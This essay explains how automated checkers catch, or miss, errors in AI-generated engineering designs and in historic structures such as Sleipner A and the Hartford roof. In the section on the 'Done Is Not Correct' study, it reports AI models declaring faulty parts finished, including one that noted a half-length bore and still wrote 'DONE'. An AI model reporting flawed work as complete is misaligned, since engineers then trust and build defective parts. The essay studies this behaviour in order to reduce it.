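Zuo and colleagues compare files in three steps. The software first turns each file into a graph, with points for the objects and facts, and lines linking each fact to the objects it concerns. It then adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is met, such as C being on the table. Finally, it looks for a way to pair the objects in one file with those in the other so that the two graphs match exactly. The authors prove that such a pairing exists if and only if the files are equivalent. However, the second step needs separate code for each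 domain to run efficiently, and they wrote it for only three.

The test also needs a correct reference file to compare with. A benchmark's makers write one, but an engineer with a new design doesn't have one. If they did, they could give it to the planner and skip the translation. Rosa and colleagues therefore use the reference file only to measure results afterwards, never inside the repair loop.

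*PDDLCoder* (2026) instead tests translations by running the resulting plans in a simulated environment. This allows for many valid ways of writing the same problem, and the paper does not claim that a translation is equivalent to the original. But the environment is also a reference, because somebody had to build it correctly. For a new design, the practical substitutes for such a reference are labelled examples, as in ARCHER, and a person who reads the translated goal before the planner starts.

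### Chip design, where the rules arrive as code

Chip designers mostly avoid translating a standard into rules, because the foundry that manufactures their chips gives them a "rule deck", a file that checking software can run directly. One rule might set the smallest gap allowed between two wires on the same layer. The designer runs the deck on the layout, gets a list of violations and corrects them.

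This works better for chips than for buildings, partly because the company that wrote the rules also runs the factory and knows what each limit is for. The layout consists of flat shapes from which the factory makes its masks, so there is little room to dispute how to measure a gap. The company can also test a limit by making chips, while a phrase like "where practicable" can't be tested. COMcheck is the nearest equivalent among the building checkers, since a government department maintains the code itself.

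Even so, most new chips don't work properly the first time. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 people, 320 of them on projects for custom chips. Only 5% of the chip group reported that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. An earlier survey found 32% in 2020, but the company changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the longer decline is less certain. Siemens has an interest in the subject because it sells verification software, but that hardly explains such a large fall in two years.

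A foundry doesn't normally manufacture a layout that breaks its rules without a special exemption, so most of the failed chips had presumably passed the deck. Participants blamed errors in the chip's logic and problems with firmware, power, timing, safety and security. The survey doesn't establish why the success rate fell. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that more failures now arise where parts of a system meet. Even when each block is correct and every formal proof succeeds, the product can fail under real operating conditions, sometimes because of an assumption no team wrote down. The foundry's deck checks whether the factory can make the chip, and the foundry has no way of knowing what the customer's firmware was supposed to do.

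## Which errors do checkers catch in computer-aided design?

CAD software stores solids exactly, so a program can measure the diameter, depth and position of every hole in a mechanical part, even though the part's designers get no rule deck from a foundry. Researchers can therefore count how many faulty parts each kind of check catches.

Some errors show up as soon as the program runs, and others only when somebody loads the part or fits it to another one. The earlier mounting plate could go wrong in all of these ways:

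| Cheapest check that reveals the error | Example in the mounting plate |
|---|---|
| Run the program | The rounding step refers to an edge that doesn't exist, so there is no solid |
| Measure the solid | The hole stops halfway through the plate |
| Change a parameter | Somebody makes the plate thicker, and the hole no longer goes through |
| Simulate a load | The plate bends too far |
| Assemble the parts and move them | The hole doesn't line up with the one in the next part |

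Checks lower in the table need more information. Measuring needs a list of required dimensions, simulation needs loads, supports and a material, and the last check needs a model of the neighbouring parts.

### Running the program

*CADEngBench* gave eight models an engineering description, pictures and requirements for each of 300 parts. Each model had one attempt to write a program for each part. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid that other CAD software could open.

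The other 1,370 failures cost little, because nobody can machine a part from a program that produced no usable solid. They are also becoming rare. The eight models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, and much stronger models have followed. Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, tested models on 106 designs, many with several parts. GPT-4o's programs ran and exported a model for 37% of the designs, GPT-5.5's for 77% and GPT-6 Astra's for 99%. (Astra ran inside OpenAI's Codex software and the others didn't, which may explain part of its lead.)

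### Measuring the solid

Of the 1,030 valid solids in *CADEngBench*, only 432 also met the stated requirements and the manufacturability limits. A checker that only ran the programs would have passed all 1,030, including the 598 (58%) that were faulty.

The requirements covered the number of solids, the overall dimensions, and the number, size and position of the holes. The manufacturability limits required walls to be at least 1.0 mm thick, and holes to be at least 2.0 mm in diameter and no deeper than eight times their diameter.

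These limits are lenient. The hole cited earlier as bad practice, 5 mm wide and 30 mm deep, would pass because its depth is only six times its width.

Some benchmarks score designs from pictures instead of measurements. In *IndustrialCAD-1400* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores each industrial assembly from three views, and measurements don't affect the main score. Pictures can show that a pump is missing, but they are a poor way to find a hole that is too shallow. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made this error in some designs, though it usually gave holes the right diameter.

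### How often a model calls a faulty part finished

An engineer will notice a crash but may miss an error in a part that opens normally, especially if the model has reported the part as finished. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) measured how often models report such faulty parts as finished. They wrote 13 tasks, mostly simple parts such as washers, flanges and stepped shafts, and 122 checks with a tolerance for each dimension. To declare a part finished, a model had to write "DONE" and state its confidence.

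The study counts an attempt as a silent failure if it produces a valid solid and the model marks it as done, but it fails at least one check. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each tried every task three times in each of three set-ups, for 156 attempts per set-up.

In the first set-up, the model wrote one program and got no feedback. In the second, software ran each version of the program and returned measurements, including the overall size, the volume, and the radius, position and length of every cylindrical feature. It didn't return the required values or a verdict, so the model itself had to compare the measurements with the specification. The software also rejected any "DONE" that came with new code, so the model could finish only after receiving measurements of its final version. In the third, the same model filled three separate roles, planning the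 part, writing the code and judging the measurements.

| Set-up | Correct parts | Attempts marked as done | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 64.1% | 98.1% | 22 (14.1%) |
| Measurements required before "DONE" | 77.6% | 80.8% | 5 (3.2%) |
| Planner, coder and checker | 61.5% | 57.1% | 4 (2.6%) |

The 14.1% figure understates the risk for an engineer because it includes programs that crashed, which an engineer would never open. Without measurements, the models marked 120 valid solids as done, and 22 of them (18.3%) were wrong. In the second set-up, 5 of 126 (4.0%) were wrong.

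The third set-up had about as few silent failures but didn't produce more correct parts, and its checker held back 11 parts that were right.

Most of the silent failures were gross errors, such as a missing recess for a screw head. Halving every tolerance would not have changed any verdict, and quadrupling them would have made only 7 of the 22 failures acceptable. The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting these failures, since it averaged 0.93 on them.

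Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 39 attempts right in the second set-up, so these parts are probably easy for the newest models. The test included no model from OpenAI or Google.

### Feedback or the rule about claims

The second set-up added both the measurements and the rule about when a model may write "DONE". To separate their effects, Rodrigues and colleagues repeated it with the same measurements but let the model mark a part as done in the same message as new code. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and the share of correct parts fell to 64.1%, the same as without measurements. They conclude that the rule accounted for most of the second set-up's improvement.

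The evidence on silent failures is weaker than that suggests. A difference of 14 against 5 could arise by chance about one time in eighteen. Qwen3.7-Max had no silent failures without the rule and two with it. Two of the four models were also run without the rule three months after they were run with it, and for one of them the later run used a different provider.

A second result looks much stronger, but it also counts failures that aren't silent. Of the attempts marked as done, 96.0% were correct with the rule and 67.6% without it. These percentages imply about 48 wrong claims without the rule, of which only 14 were silent failures. In the others, the program hadn't produced a valid solid, which anyone would notice on running it. The rule clearly stops models from claiming success for broken programs, and it probably reduces silent failures too.

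A model can have a part's measurements and still accept a faulty design. In one attempt with the rule, DeepSeek V3.2 designed a bushing, a sleeve that lines a hole. The bushing needed a 20 mm bore along its full 30 mm length, but the bore stopped after 15 mm. The measurements included this figure, and the model wrote in its last message that the bore was half the required length, yet it still ended the message with "DONE".

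A checker that compared 15 with 30 would have rejected the part. Where someone has written the requirements in a form software can run, as in LLM-Modulo, the checker's result determines whether a design passes, regardless of what the model claims. The rule is most useful where the only specification is a paragraph of text, and it takes almost no effort to enforce.

### Errors in the checker itself

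Rodrigues and colleagues also found that their first set of checks was too lenient. One model drilled holes 5 mm deep into a plate 8 mm thick, when they should have gone all the way through. The plate passed because the hole diameters were correct and the original checks didn't test depth.

Checks added after an engineering review covered hole depth, the position of each hole in a bolt circle, the centre of mass, the number of separate bodies and the volume. Regrading 519 stored attempts with these checks changed 18 verdicts from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, as expected, since the new checks mostly add ways to fail.

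Seventeen of those 18 were silent failures. The whole set contained 48 silent failures, so the first version of the checker had missed more than a third of them. It had these coverage gaps even though its authors had set out to measure silent failures, and on parts as simple as a plate with four holes. A company that writes its checks once and never audits them should expect to miss a larger share.

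### A bracket with two readings

A checker can also be too strict. Reddy G, a practising mechanical engineer who had not written the specifications or the checks, judged 81 of the parts without seeing the checker's results. His judgments matched those results on 67 parts. Ten of the 14 disagreements were on one task, an L-shaped bracket.

The specification called for a base of 60 mm by 40 mm and an upright wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep overall if the wall stands on the base, or 48 mm if the wall stands behind it. The checker accepted only 40 mm, but Reddy G read the specification as 48 mm. The authors defend the 40 mm reading by pointing out that engineers usually give the overall length of each leg of a bracket.

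Measurements can't settle which bracket is right, because both match a reasonable reading of the text, so somebody has to ask the customer. The bracket task accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three set-ups, and Reddy G would have passed nine of the 13. Without this task, the rate of silent failures falls to 11.1% for a single attempt and 1.4% with measurements and the rule, so the improvement doesn't depend on this task.

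Outside the bracket task, Reddy G changed four verdicts from fail to pass. Three of these had counted as silent failures, and accepting his judgement would lower the main figures from 22 to 20 and from 5 to 4.

Again excluding the bracket, he didn't reject any part that the checker had passed. That is mildly reassuring about false accepts, but the sample contained only 25 passes, and he worked from the same written specifications as the checker.

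### Changing one parameter

Engineers often reuse a CAD model by changing a dimension, and a program that generates a correct model at one size can fail at another. *CADEngBench* tests this by rebuilding each part with one named parameter at its default, at intermediate values and at the ends of its permitted range. At every setting, the program has to produce a valid solid, change the right feature by the right amount, and preserve the features that should stay the same.

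Of the 2,330 programs that the benchmark could score on this test, 699 passed. Most of the others never produced a valid solid, but roughly three in ten of the programs that did produce one also failed.

One program from Gemini 3 Flash had a parameter for a chamfer, a sloping cut along an edge. The part passed every check at its default size, but measurements at a single size cannot show whether changing a parameter changes the part. The checking software then tried six values for the chamfer and got six identical solids, so the parameter had no effect.

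A flange, a disc with a ring of bolt holes, had a less obvious fault. Its program wrongly made the sizes of its central cone's base and the circle of bolt holes depend on the flange's outer radius. This did no harm at the default size, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference design. Both are far below the benchmark's limit of 125 MPa, so the flange would not have broken under the test load. But stress rises in proportion to load in this analysis, so the small flange would reach the limit at about a third of the load the reference could carry.

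Verdicts that change with simulation size are uncommon but worth looking for. The benchmark compared simulations at several sizes in 435 cases, and in 22 of them the verdict at another size differed from the verdict at the default size.

One likely cause is that models choose the wrong construction steps. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the source of about half the parts in this test, found that models often replace operations such as twisting or sweeping a profile with plain extrusions. The resulting part may look similar but behave differently when somebody edits it.

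Stronger AI models still make these errors. Zou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra turn 11 finished shapes into editable CAD models, and six were good enough for editing tests. They tested ten dimension changes on each of the six, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. Only four of the 11 models passed every test.

Editing an existing design is less error-prone than generating a new one. In *CADEngBench*, 66% of requested edits to supplied CAD models succeeded, compared with 30% of new programs on the parameter test. Simple additions succeeded most often, with a separate body added successfully in 247 of 248 cases, but edits to parts built up by joining and cutting worked less than half the time.

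### Simulating loads and behaviour

A part can have every dimension right and still be too weak. *CADEngBench* ran finite element analyses on 164 of its parts, applying the same material, supports and loads to the generated design and the reference. Of 1,809 attempts, 573 failed because the software couldn't divide the part into elements or couldn't find the surfaces that should carry the supports and loads, and only five failed because of the solver.

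Another 554 attempts completed the simulation but exceeded a limit or differed too much from the reference, and 593 passed. Almost half of the completed simulations therefore failed, so a firm that treated completion as a pass would accept many faulty parts. A new design has no reference, so it could be checked only against the absolute limits on stress and deformation.

Each type of analysis also finds only the errors it tests for. The benchmark doesn't test for buckling, for example, but Son and colleagues do. Their 50 design briefs include the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle, which has to survive several kinds of impact and have a buckling load at least 1.5 times the load in a rollover. A frame whose tubes all have the right diameter can still fail the buckling requirement.

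Agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made 400 first attempts, and none met every requirement of its brief. Repeated reports from the simulator helped considerably. GPT-5.5 met 38.8% of the requirements after two attempts. In the longest run, which averaged 68 minutes per design, it met 60.5%, and nine of the 50 designs met every requirement. One repaired design, a spacecraft panel, looked almost the same before and after the repair because the error was in its density and mass.

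Some designs have no shape to measure. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, robotics and chip design. One typical task is to design a controller that keeps a tank at the right temperature. A simulation over time can show whether the temperature overshoots or takes too long to settle. Checking only that the controller's settings are within range would not reveal either problem.

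The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of these tasks. After ten rounds of simulator feedback on a subset of 71 tasks, it passed nearly 60%, but no model solved any of the analogue chip designs. Those models are now old, so the paper's manual analysis of why three of them failed is more useful than their scores. The most common causes were missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints, while arithmetic errors appeared in at most 9% of cases. Of these, a checker is best suited to finding broken constraints.

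### Assembling the parts and moving them

Parts that are correct individually may not fit together. Dong and colleagues compare each design with a list of its intended parts and connections, and check whether parts are missing, overlap or connect in the wrong way. For joints where a peg fits into a rectangular socket, they also measure the clearance:

clearance = width of socket − width of peg.

GPT-6 Astra's clearances differed from the reference by 0.33 mm on average. If a socket meant to be 20.3 mm wide comes out 0.33 mm too narrow, a 20.0 mm peg won't go in, although both parts would look right in a drawing.

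| Model | Program runs | Valid geometry, no overlapping parts | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | 66.0% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 58.5% | 23.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 produced 81 designs that ran, and all of them consisted of properly closed solids, but in 17 of them two parts occupied the same space. The overlap check caught these errors, which a checker that examined each part separately would have missed.

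The last column is less reliable than the others because it includes a vision model's judgment, based on drawings, of whether the object would work. The software also examines only the finished assembly, so it can't detect whether the parts could be put into position. Nobody has built the reference designs either.

In three cases, Zou and colleagues tried to assemble parts that GPT-6 Astra had built from engineering drawings. The parts fitted in one case, two parts overlapped in another, and missing features and wrong dimensions made assembly impossible in the third.

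Motion is harder still. *CADEngBench* tested eight models on 120 pairs of finished parts. For each pair, a model had to identify which surfaces meet, what kind of joint connects them and where its axis lies. A physics simulator then tested whether the joint allowed the right movements and blocked the others. In 542 of the 960 answers, the model's first choice was the right pair of surfaces. Only 143 also had the right kind of joint, and only 110, or 11.5% of all answers, passed the whole test. A model can find the right surfaces but choose the wrong joint because, for example, a pin in a slot can both turn and slide, and the model may account for only one of these movements.

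The low score may exaggerate the errors, because the benchmark accepts only joints that appear in its source data. Two flat parts can often be fixed together in several workable ways.

The simulator caught little in this test because the comparison with the recorded joint had already found the errors, and every joint that was specified correctly also moved correctly. An engineer designing a new hinge has no recorded joint to compare it with, so a motion simulation may be the first check to show that the hinge can't open.

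## Does the checker's model match the built object?

A check with a motion simulator or a beam formula can use the right rule and correct arithmetic and still pass a design that will fail, because its model of the object is wrong or incomplete.

### A beam that buckles sideways

The IPE 270 floor beam in the earlier example passed the stress and deflection checks, which both assume that the beam bends straight down. But the load compresses the top flange, the upper of the two horizontal plates in the I shape, and a long thin strip under compression tends to bow sideways. The bottom flange is in tension and stays straighter, so the beam twists as it bows. Engineers call this lateral-torsional buckling. A concrete slab fixed to the top flange prevents it, but without a slab or other sideways support the beam needs a third check.

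Eurocode 3, the European standard for steel structures, requires four steps. The calculation below assumes that both ends of the beam are held against twisting and sideways movement, nothing holds it in between, and the load acts at mid-depth.

1. **Strength without buckling.** The plastic section modulus, which allows the whole section to yield, is 484 cm³. Multiplied by 235 MPa, it gives 113.7 kNm.

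2. **Critical moment.** This is the moment at which a perfectly straight, perfectly elastic beam would buckle. The formula in Access Steel's *NCCI* (2008), a design guide, becomes

 M_cr = C₁ × (π²EI_z / L²) × √(I_w/I_z + L²GI_t / (π²EI_z)).

I_z (420 cm⁴) measures stiffness against sideways bending, I_t (15.9 cm⁴) measures stiffness against twisting, and I_w (70,600 cm⁶) measures the extra resistance the flanges provide when the beam twists. G (80,770 MPa) is the shear stiffness of steel, and C₁ is 1.127 for a uniform load. The result is 1.127 × 241.8 kN × 0.264 m, or about 72 kNm.

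3. **Slenderness.** λ = √(113.7 / 72) = 1.26.

4. **Reduction for imperfections.** Real beams are slightly bent and contain stresses from rolling, so they buckle below the critical moment. The general method uses

 φ = 0.5 × [1 + 0.21(λ − 0.2) + λ²] and χ = 1 / (φ + √(φ² − λ²)).

 Here φ is 1.40 and χ is 0.496, so the resistance is 0.496 × 113.7, or about 56 kNm.

The load produces a moment of 67.5 kNm, so the beam fails with a utilisation of 1.20.

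The standard also permits another method for rolled sections like this one. Hughes (2009), in *Choice of lateral-torsional buckling curves*, describes its results as generally more favourable. It raises χ to 0.557 and the resistance to 63 kNm, which is still too low. If the load sits on the top flange, it moves sideways with the flange and pushes it further over, so both figures fall:

| Where the load acts | Resistance, general method | Resistance, rolled-section method |
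|---|---|---|
| Mid-depth | 56 kNm | 63 kNm |
| Top flange | 47 kNm | 54 kNm |

These comparisons are lenient because the 67.5 kNm moment includes no safety factors. With the factors from the earlier example, the moment is 98 kNm and the utilisation is between 1.5 and 1.7, even with the load at mid-depth.

A checker that tests only stress and deflection accepts this beam. With the buckling test, a repair loop would move up to an IPE 300, which has a resistance of about 78 kNm by the general method. With the load on the top flange, its resistance is only about 64 kNm and it fails again. A single sideways support at midspan would solve the problem more cheaply. It raises the resistance of the IPE 270 to about 89 kNm, even on the cautious assumption that the moment is constant along the beam.

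Adding the test can also introduce new errors. The rolled-section method uses a lower resistance curve for sections more than twice as deep as they are wide. *Steel Buildings in Europe* gives a worked example with a section 330 mm deep and 160 mm wide. Its depth-to-width ratio is 2.06, so the lower curve applies. The IPE 270 has a ratio of exactly 2. If a programmer writes "less than 2" where the standard means "at most 2", its calculated resistance drops from 63 to 57 kNm. That error is on the safe side, but using the higher curve for a section with a ratio above 2 would overstate its resistance.

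The rules are also changing. Knobloch and Bours (2025), in *The second generation Eurocodes*, explain that the new edition has fewer alternative methods for this check. They found little change in many everyday cases, but better accuracy in some important ones, especially beams loaded on the top flange.

### The wrong support

A checker can test for the right failure mode and still start from the wrong supports. The floor beam rests on simple supports, so its ends can rotate. Suppose the planner's model treats the ends as rigidly fixed instead. The greatest moment falls from wL²/8 to wL²/12, and the deflection falls to a fifth. An IPE 200, three sizes smaller than the IPE 270, would then pass:

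| IPE 200 under 15 kN/m | Ends modelled as rigid | Ends as built, free to rotate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest moment | 45 kNm | 67.5 kNm | |
| Stress | 232 MPa | 347 MPa | 235 MPa |
| Deflection | 12 mm | 62 mm | 24 mm |

The calculated 347 MPa is well above the yield stress, so the real beam would bend permanently or collapse.

Automatic set-ups make this kind of mismatch likely. *PhyCAD* holds and pulls each part at the two surfaces whose centres lie farthest apart. This is a reasonable way to prepare tens of thousands of training tasks, but the choice of surfaces depends only on the part's shape, so a bracket that will carry a shelf is tested in tension along its longest direction.

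The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut shows that a wrong support can bring down a real structure. The roof was a steel space frame, a three-dimensional grid of bars, measuring 91 m by 110 m. Its engineers relied on an advanced computer analysis to justify an unusual, money-saving design. On 18 January 1978 it fell 25 m onto the arena floor under heavy snow, a few hours after about five thousand basketball fans had left. Nobody was hurt.

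*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) summarises the investigation by Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm the city's panel hired. The bars in the top layer were in compression and could buckle like the flange of the floor beam. The design assumed braces every 15 feet, but the bars on the outer edges had effective braces only every 30 feet, and the interior bars were only partially braced between their ends.

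The force at which a slender bar buckles is inversely proportional to the square of its unbraced length, so doubling the length removes 75% of its capacity. The braces also met the bars through flexible connections, which weakened them further. Martin (1999), in *Hartford Civic Center Arena Roof Collapse*, lists the permitted forces for the typical connections, given here in kips (thousands of pounds):

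| Bars in the top layer | Permitted force, as assumed | Permitted force, as built | Overload found |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and west edges | 160 | 15.4 | 852% |
| North and south edges | 185 | 59 | 213% |
| Interior, east–west | 625 | 363 | 72% |

An overload of 213% means that the force was 3.13 times the permitted 59 kips, or about 185 kips. That is almost exactly what the design permitted. The same calculation gives about 147 kips for the east and west edges and 624 for the interior. A checker that used the designers' assumptions would therefore have found utilisations between 0.92 and 1.00 and passed all three groups. (The overloads presumably refer to the full design load, which would help explain how the roof stood for five years.)

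The designers had also estimated the frame's weight at 18 pounds per square foot, when it was actually 23. But the total load on the night was 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 that the roof should have been able to carry. The weight error was therefore small compared with the error in the bracing.

The computer model included the top and bottom layers and the main diagonals, but not the intermediate bars meant to provide the bracing. It also applied the roof load only at the main joints, although some posts rested on the middle of a bar and bent it. Lev Zetlin Associates concluded that a model with the missing bars and loads would have shown the designer the instability.

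Investigators disagreed about how the collapse began. Another firm, Loomis and Loomis, also blamed gross design errors but thought the bars had failed by twisting, a form of buckling that designers often overlook. A checker with a test for ordinary buckling might therefore still have missed the failure the firm identified. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard.

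### The wrong mesh

Sleipner A was a gas and oil platform in the North Sea, designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 m high. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering the first base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for fitting the deck. They heard a loud bang, and water rushed into one of the shafts. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. The total economic loss was about $700 million.

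The base consisted of 24 large cells. Where cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells, which filled with sea water. The water pressed outward on the tricell walls, and one wall failed.

The designers had calculated the forces by finite element analysis, using a model that divided the structure into 23,000 elements. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports the platform owner's finding that the model's shear forces for the failed area were only 53% of the correct values. Shear forces tend to slide one slice of the wall past the next. SINTEF, the research institute that advised the investigation, attributed the loss to this error combined with poor anchorage of the steel reinforcement.

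NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a training exercise from an engineering simulation association, reconstructs the calculation on a simplified tricell. The wall spans 5 m and carries a pressure of one unit per metre, so by symmetry each end must carry half the load, or 2.5 units, which can be worked out without a finite element program. When the exercise used a coarse mesh of distorted elements like the original, the shear came out 48% too low where the program calculated it and 62% below the true value at the critical section.

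The answer also depends on how the engineer reads the results. Finite element programs calculate forces at the corners of elements and stresses inside them. In the simplified model, the corner forces gave the correct shear of 2.5 on every mesh. Adding up the stresses across the same section gave a shear with the wrong sign on the coarse meshes, and even on the finest mesh the result varied by about 20% depending on which side of the section the engineer used.

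Benchmark tests of the solver would not have caught this. SINTEF's summary identifies the program as NASTRAN, a popular finite element package, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it solved its equations wrongly. The engineers gave it a mesh too crude to calculate the stresses they wanted accurately. For the same reason, the ten standard problems in the earlier structural framework don't protect against a bad mesh for another problem.

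A better mesh might not have saved the platform either. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, give the wall's strength as the height of water it could resist:

| | Height of water |
|---|---|
| Wall had to resist safely | 70 m |
| Wall had to reach before failing, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Failure predicted by the concrete code's rule | 120 m |
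| Failure predicted by a later, more realistic analysis | 62 m |
| Actual failure | about 65 m |

The design code's rule overestimated how much compression along the wall would help it resist shear. A checker that applied this rule correctly would have accepted the wall, because 120 m is more than 105 m, so the design code was partly at fault. Statoil, the owner, also concluded that the joint needed its own detailed analysis, and that correct forces alone would therefore not have produced a correct design. The builder later had eight full-scale sections tested. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Draugen Industriminne, 2018) reports that the tests confirmed the engineers' explanation.

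Collins and colleagues describe a process that resembles a modern automatic checker. Software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations and selected the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. The software underestimated the force on the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it didn't select them, and the people who might have noticed the error had no reason to look there. The project's formal quality assurance also missed the error.

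The engineers went back to hand calculations to design the replacement. They had finished the design and most of the construction by the time the new computer results arrived.

### Leaving out the most stressed material

A finer mesh usually brings the calculated stress closer to the true value, but not at a perfectly sharp inner corner, where the equations give an infinite stress. Each refinement there produces a higher number, so the result depends more on the mesh than on the part. Real corners are always slightly rounded, and steel yields a little, which keeps the stress far below such values. NAFEMS notes that engineers often ignore these peaks as products of an idealised model.

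*PhyCAD* ignores them automatically. It compares the limit with the stress that 99% of the part's volume does not exceed. This prevents one bad element from making a sound part fail the check, and it makes the result less sensitive to the mesh. The choice is defensible for a ductile steel part under a single steady load.

But the software also discards real peaks. Suppose a plate 200 mm long and 100 mm wide has a 10 mm hole in the middle and is pulled lengthwise, with an average stress of 80 MPa. The stress at the edge of the hole is about three times the average, or 240 MPa, but more than 3 mm from the edge it is below 120 MPa everywhere. A ring 3 mm wide around the hole makes up 0.6% of the plate, so the 99% measure must be below 120 MPa. That is half the real peak or less, and the plate would pass a limit of 150 MPa.

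If the load is applied and removed many thousands of times, how long the plate lasts depends on the peak stress, because fatigue cracks tend to start where the stress is highest. The Alexander L. Kielland, a platform that housed workers in the North Sea, capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. TWI's *Alexander L Kielland accommodation platform* traces the failure to fatigue in one brace. The crack grew from the small welds that attached a support for a hydrophone, an underwater microphone. After that brace broke, the five others that joined the same column to the platform failed too. The welds around the hydrophone support were a tiny part of the platform's volume, so a 99% measure would almost certainly have left them out.

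Engineers have better ways than a percentile to separate real stress peaks from artificial ones, and Knobloch and Bours list two from the new fatigue rules. In the hot-spot method, the engineer reads the stress a short way from the weld and extends the trend to the weld's edge, which leaves out the artificial spike but keeps the real rise. In the notch method, the engineer gives the corner a small, defined radius so that the peak has a finite value. Both methods need more care, and someone has to identify the welds and corners where they apply.

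### What was drawn and what was built

The hydrophone welds were already cracked before fatigue made the cracks grow. A CAD model shows a sound weld, so calculations on that model cannot find cracks that exist only in the built object.

Builders also change designs for good reasons, as they did with the rods of the Hyatt Regency walkways. In Hartford, according to Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, the construction manager changed the roofing material after the frame was in place, which added 20% to the dead load. Investigators also found some diagonal bars in the wrong position. Sleipner A, by contrast, was built as drawn, and Statoil found no construction faults that could have caused the accident.

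For the floor beam, a row of missing fixings could be enough to invalidate the check. The checker can reasonably skip the buckling test if the drawing shows a slab attached to the top flange, but the beam's resistance may fall to the 56 kNm calculated above if the contractor leaves out the fixings. The resistance may be just as low for a few weeks during construction, when the beam may carry materials before the slab exists.

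Measuring the structure can often reveal such a mismatch. The Hartford analysis predicted that the middle of the roof would sag 13 inches, but once the frame was in position, the measured sag was twice that. The engineers replied that differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then had trouble fitting panels to the distorted frame, and a construction photograph shows two bowed bars. The city had also skipped the independent review it usually required for projects of this size.

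### What safety factors cover

Safety factors cover uncertainty about loads and material strength, but not necessarily errors like these. *Reliability Requirements* describes how the designer increases the loads, as in the earlier example, and reduces the material's characteristic strength, so that the real load is unlikely to be higher than the calculation assumes and the real strength is unlikely to be lower.

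The committees that write the standards choose these factors from data on variability. Knobloch and Bours show that the new steel rules list the variability they assume for steel strength and the dimensions of rolled sections. A steelmaker's products fit the strength assumptions if no more than 5% of its output falls below one listed strength and no more than 0.12% falls below a second, lower one. The factor for buckling has to be higher if a country lets designers take the strength from the general table in Eurocode 3 instead of the product standard. A checker that uses the table's strength with the lower factor leaves less margin than intended, although both numbers come from the standard.

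The usual measure of the resulting safety is the reliability index β. If resistance R and load effect E both follow a normal distribution and vary independently, then

β = (average of R − average of E) / √(σ_R² + σ_E²),

where σ is the standard deviation. A higher β means a lower probability of failure. The Eurocodes' target for ordinary buildings is 3.8 over 50 years, or about one failure in 14,000.

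In an invented example, a beam's resistance averages 130 kNm with a standard deviation of 10, and the moment averages 70 kNm with a standard deviation of 12. β is 60 / 15.6, or about 3.8, which meets the target. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody left out the sideways support, which halves the average resistance to 65 kNm. With that error, β is −0.3 and the beam fails 63% of the time. The overall probability of failure is about 0.6%, roughly a hundred times what it would be if the error were impossible, and almost all of it comes from the error.

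The calibration of safety factors leaves out such gross errors, and a factor large enough to cover them would be prohibitively expensive. At Sleipner, the true shear was 1.9 times the calculated value (1 / 0.53), which alone exceeds the safety factor of 1.5. The force on the east and west edges of the Hartford roof was 9.5 times the permitted force. The safety margin may still absorb a small misjudgement, but that leaves less margin for weak steel or heavy snow.

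### How far better checkers narrow the gap

Defenders of automatic checking can reply that most of these faults have known remedies. Steel design textbooks cover sideways (lateral-torsional) buckling, so developers can add a test for it. The new Eurocode 3 also makes this test harder to overlook. Knobloch and Bours reproduce its flow chart for choosing among six methods of analysis, which range from a simple calculation on a perfect frame to a full three-dimensional one with imperfections and twisting. One step in the chart is to determine whether lateral-torsional buckling can be neglected. A checker that follows the whole chart has to complete this step before it can accept a beam on bending strength alone.

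A solver that models more of the beam's behaviour can find some failures without a separate rule for each. *Structural steel design assisted by finite element analysis* (Dunai, Kövesdi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a part of Eurocode 3, published in 2025, that covers this approach. The most complete type of analysis includes large movements, yielding and initial imperfections, and calculates the collapse load directly. It would find the sideways buckling of the IPE 270 if the model is three-dimensional and the beam starts slightly crooked. In a perfectly straight and symmetrical model, nothing pushes the beam sideways, so the simulated beam may keep bending downward past the point where a real one would have buckled.

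The same rules require designers to verify and validate their models. If the utilisation from an advanced analysis differs from the traditional result by more than 15–20%, the designer has to show that the model is appropriate. A similar check for concrete would have exposed the bad mesh at Sleipner, where a one-line hand calculation gives the shear as half the load on the wall. It would not have exposed the code's faulty strength rule, because that rule was the traditional method. In Hartford, a hand calculation would have matched the computer's result if it had assumed the same 15-foot bracing.

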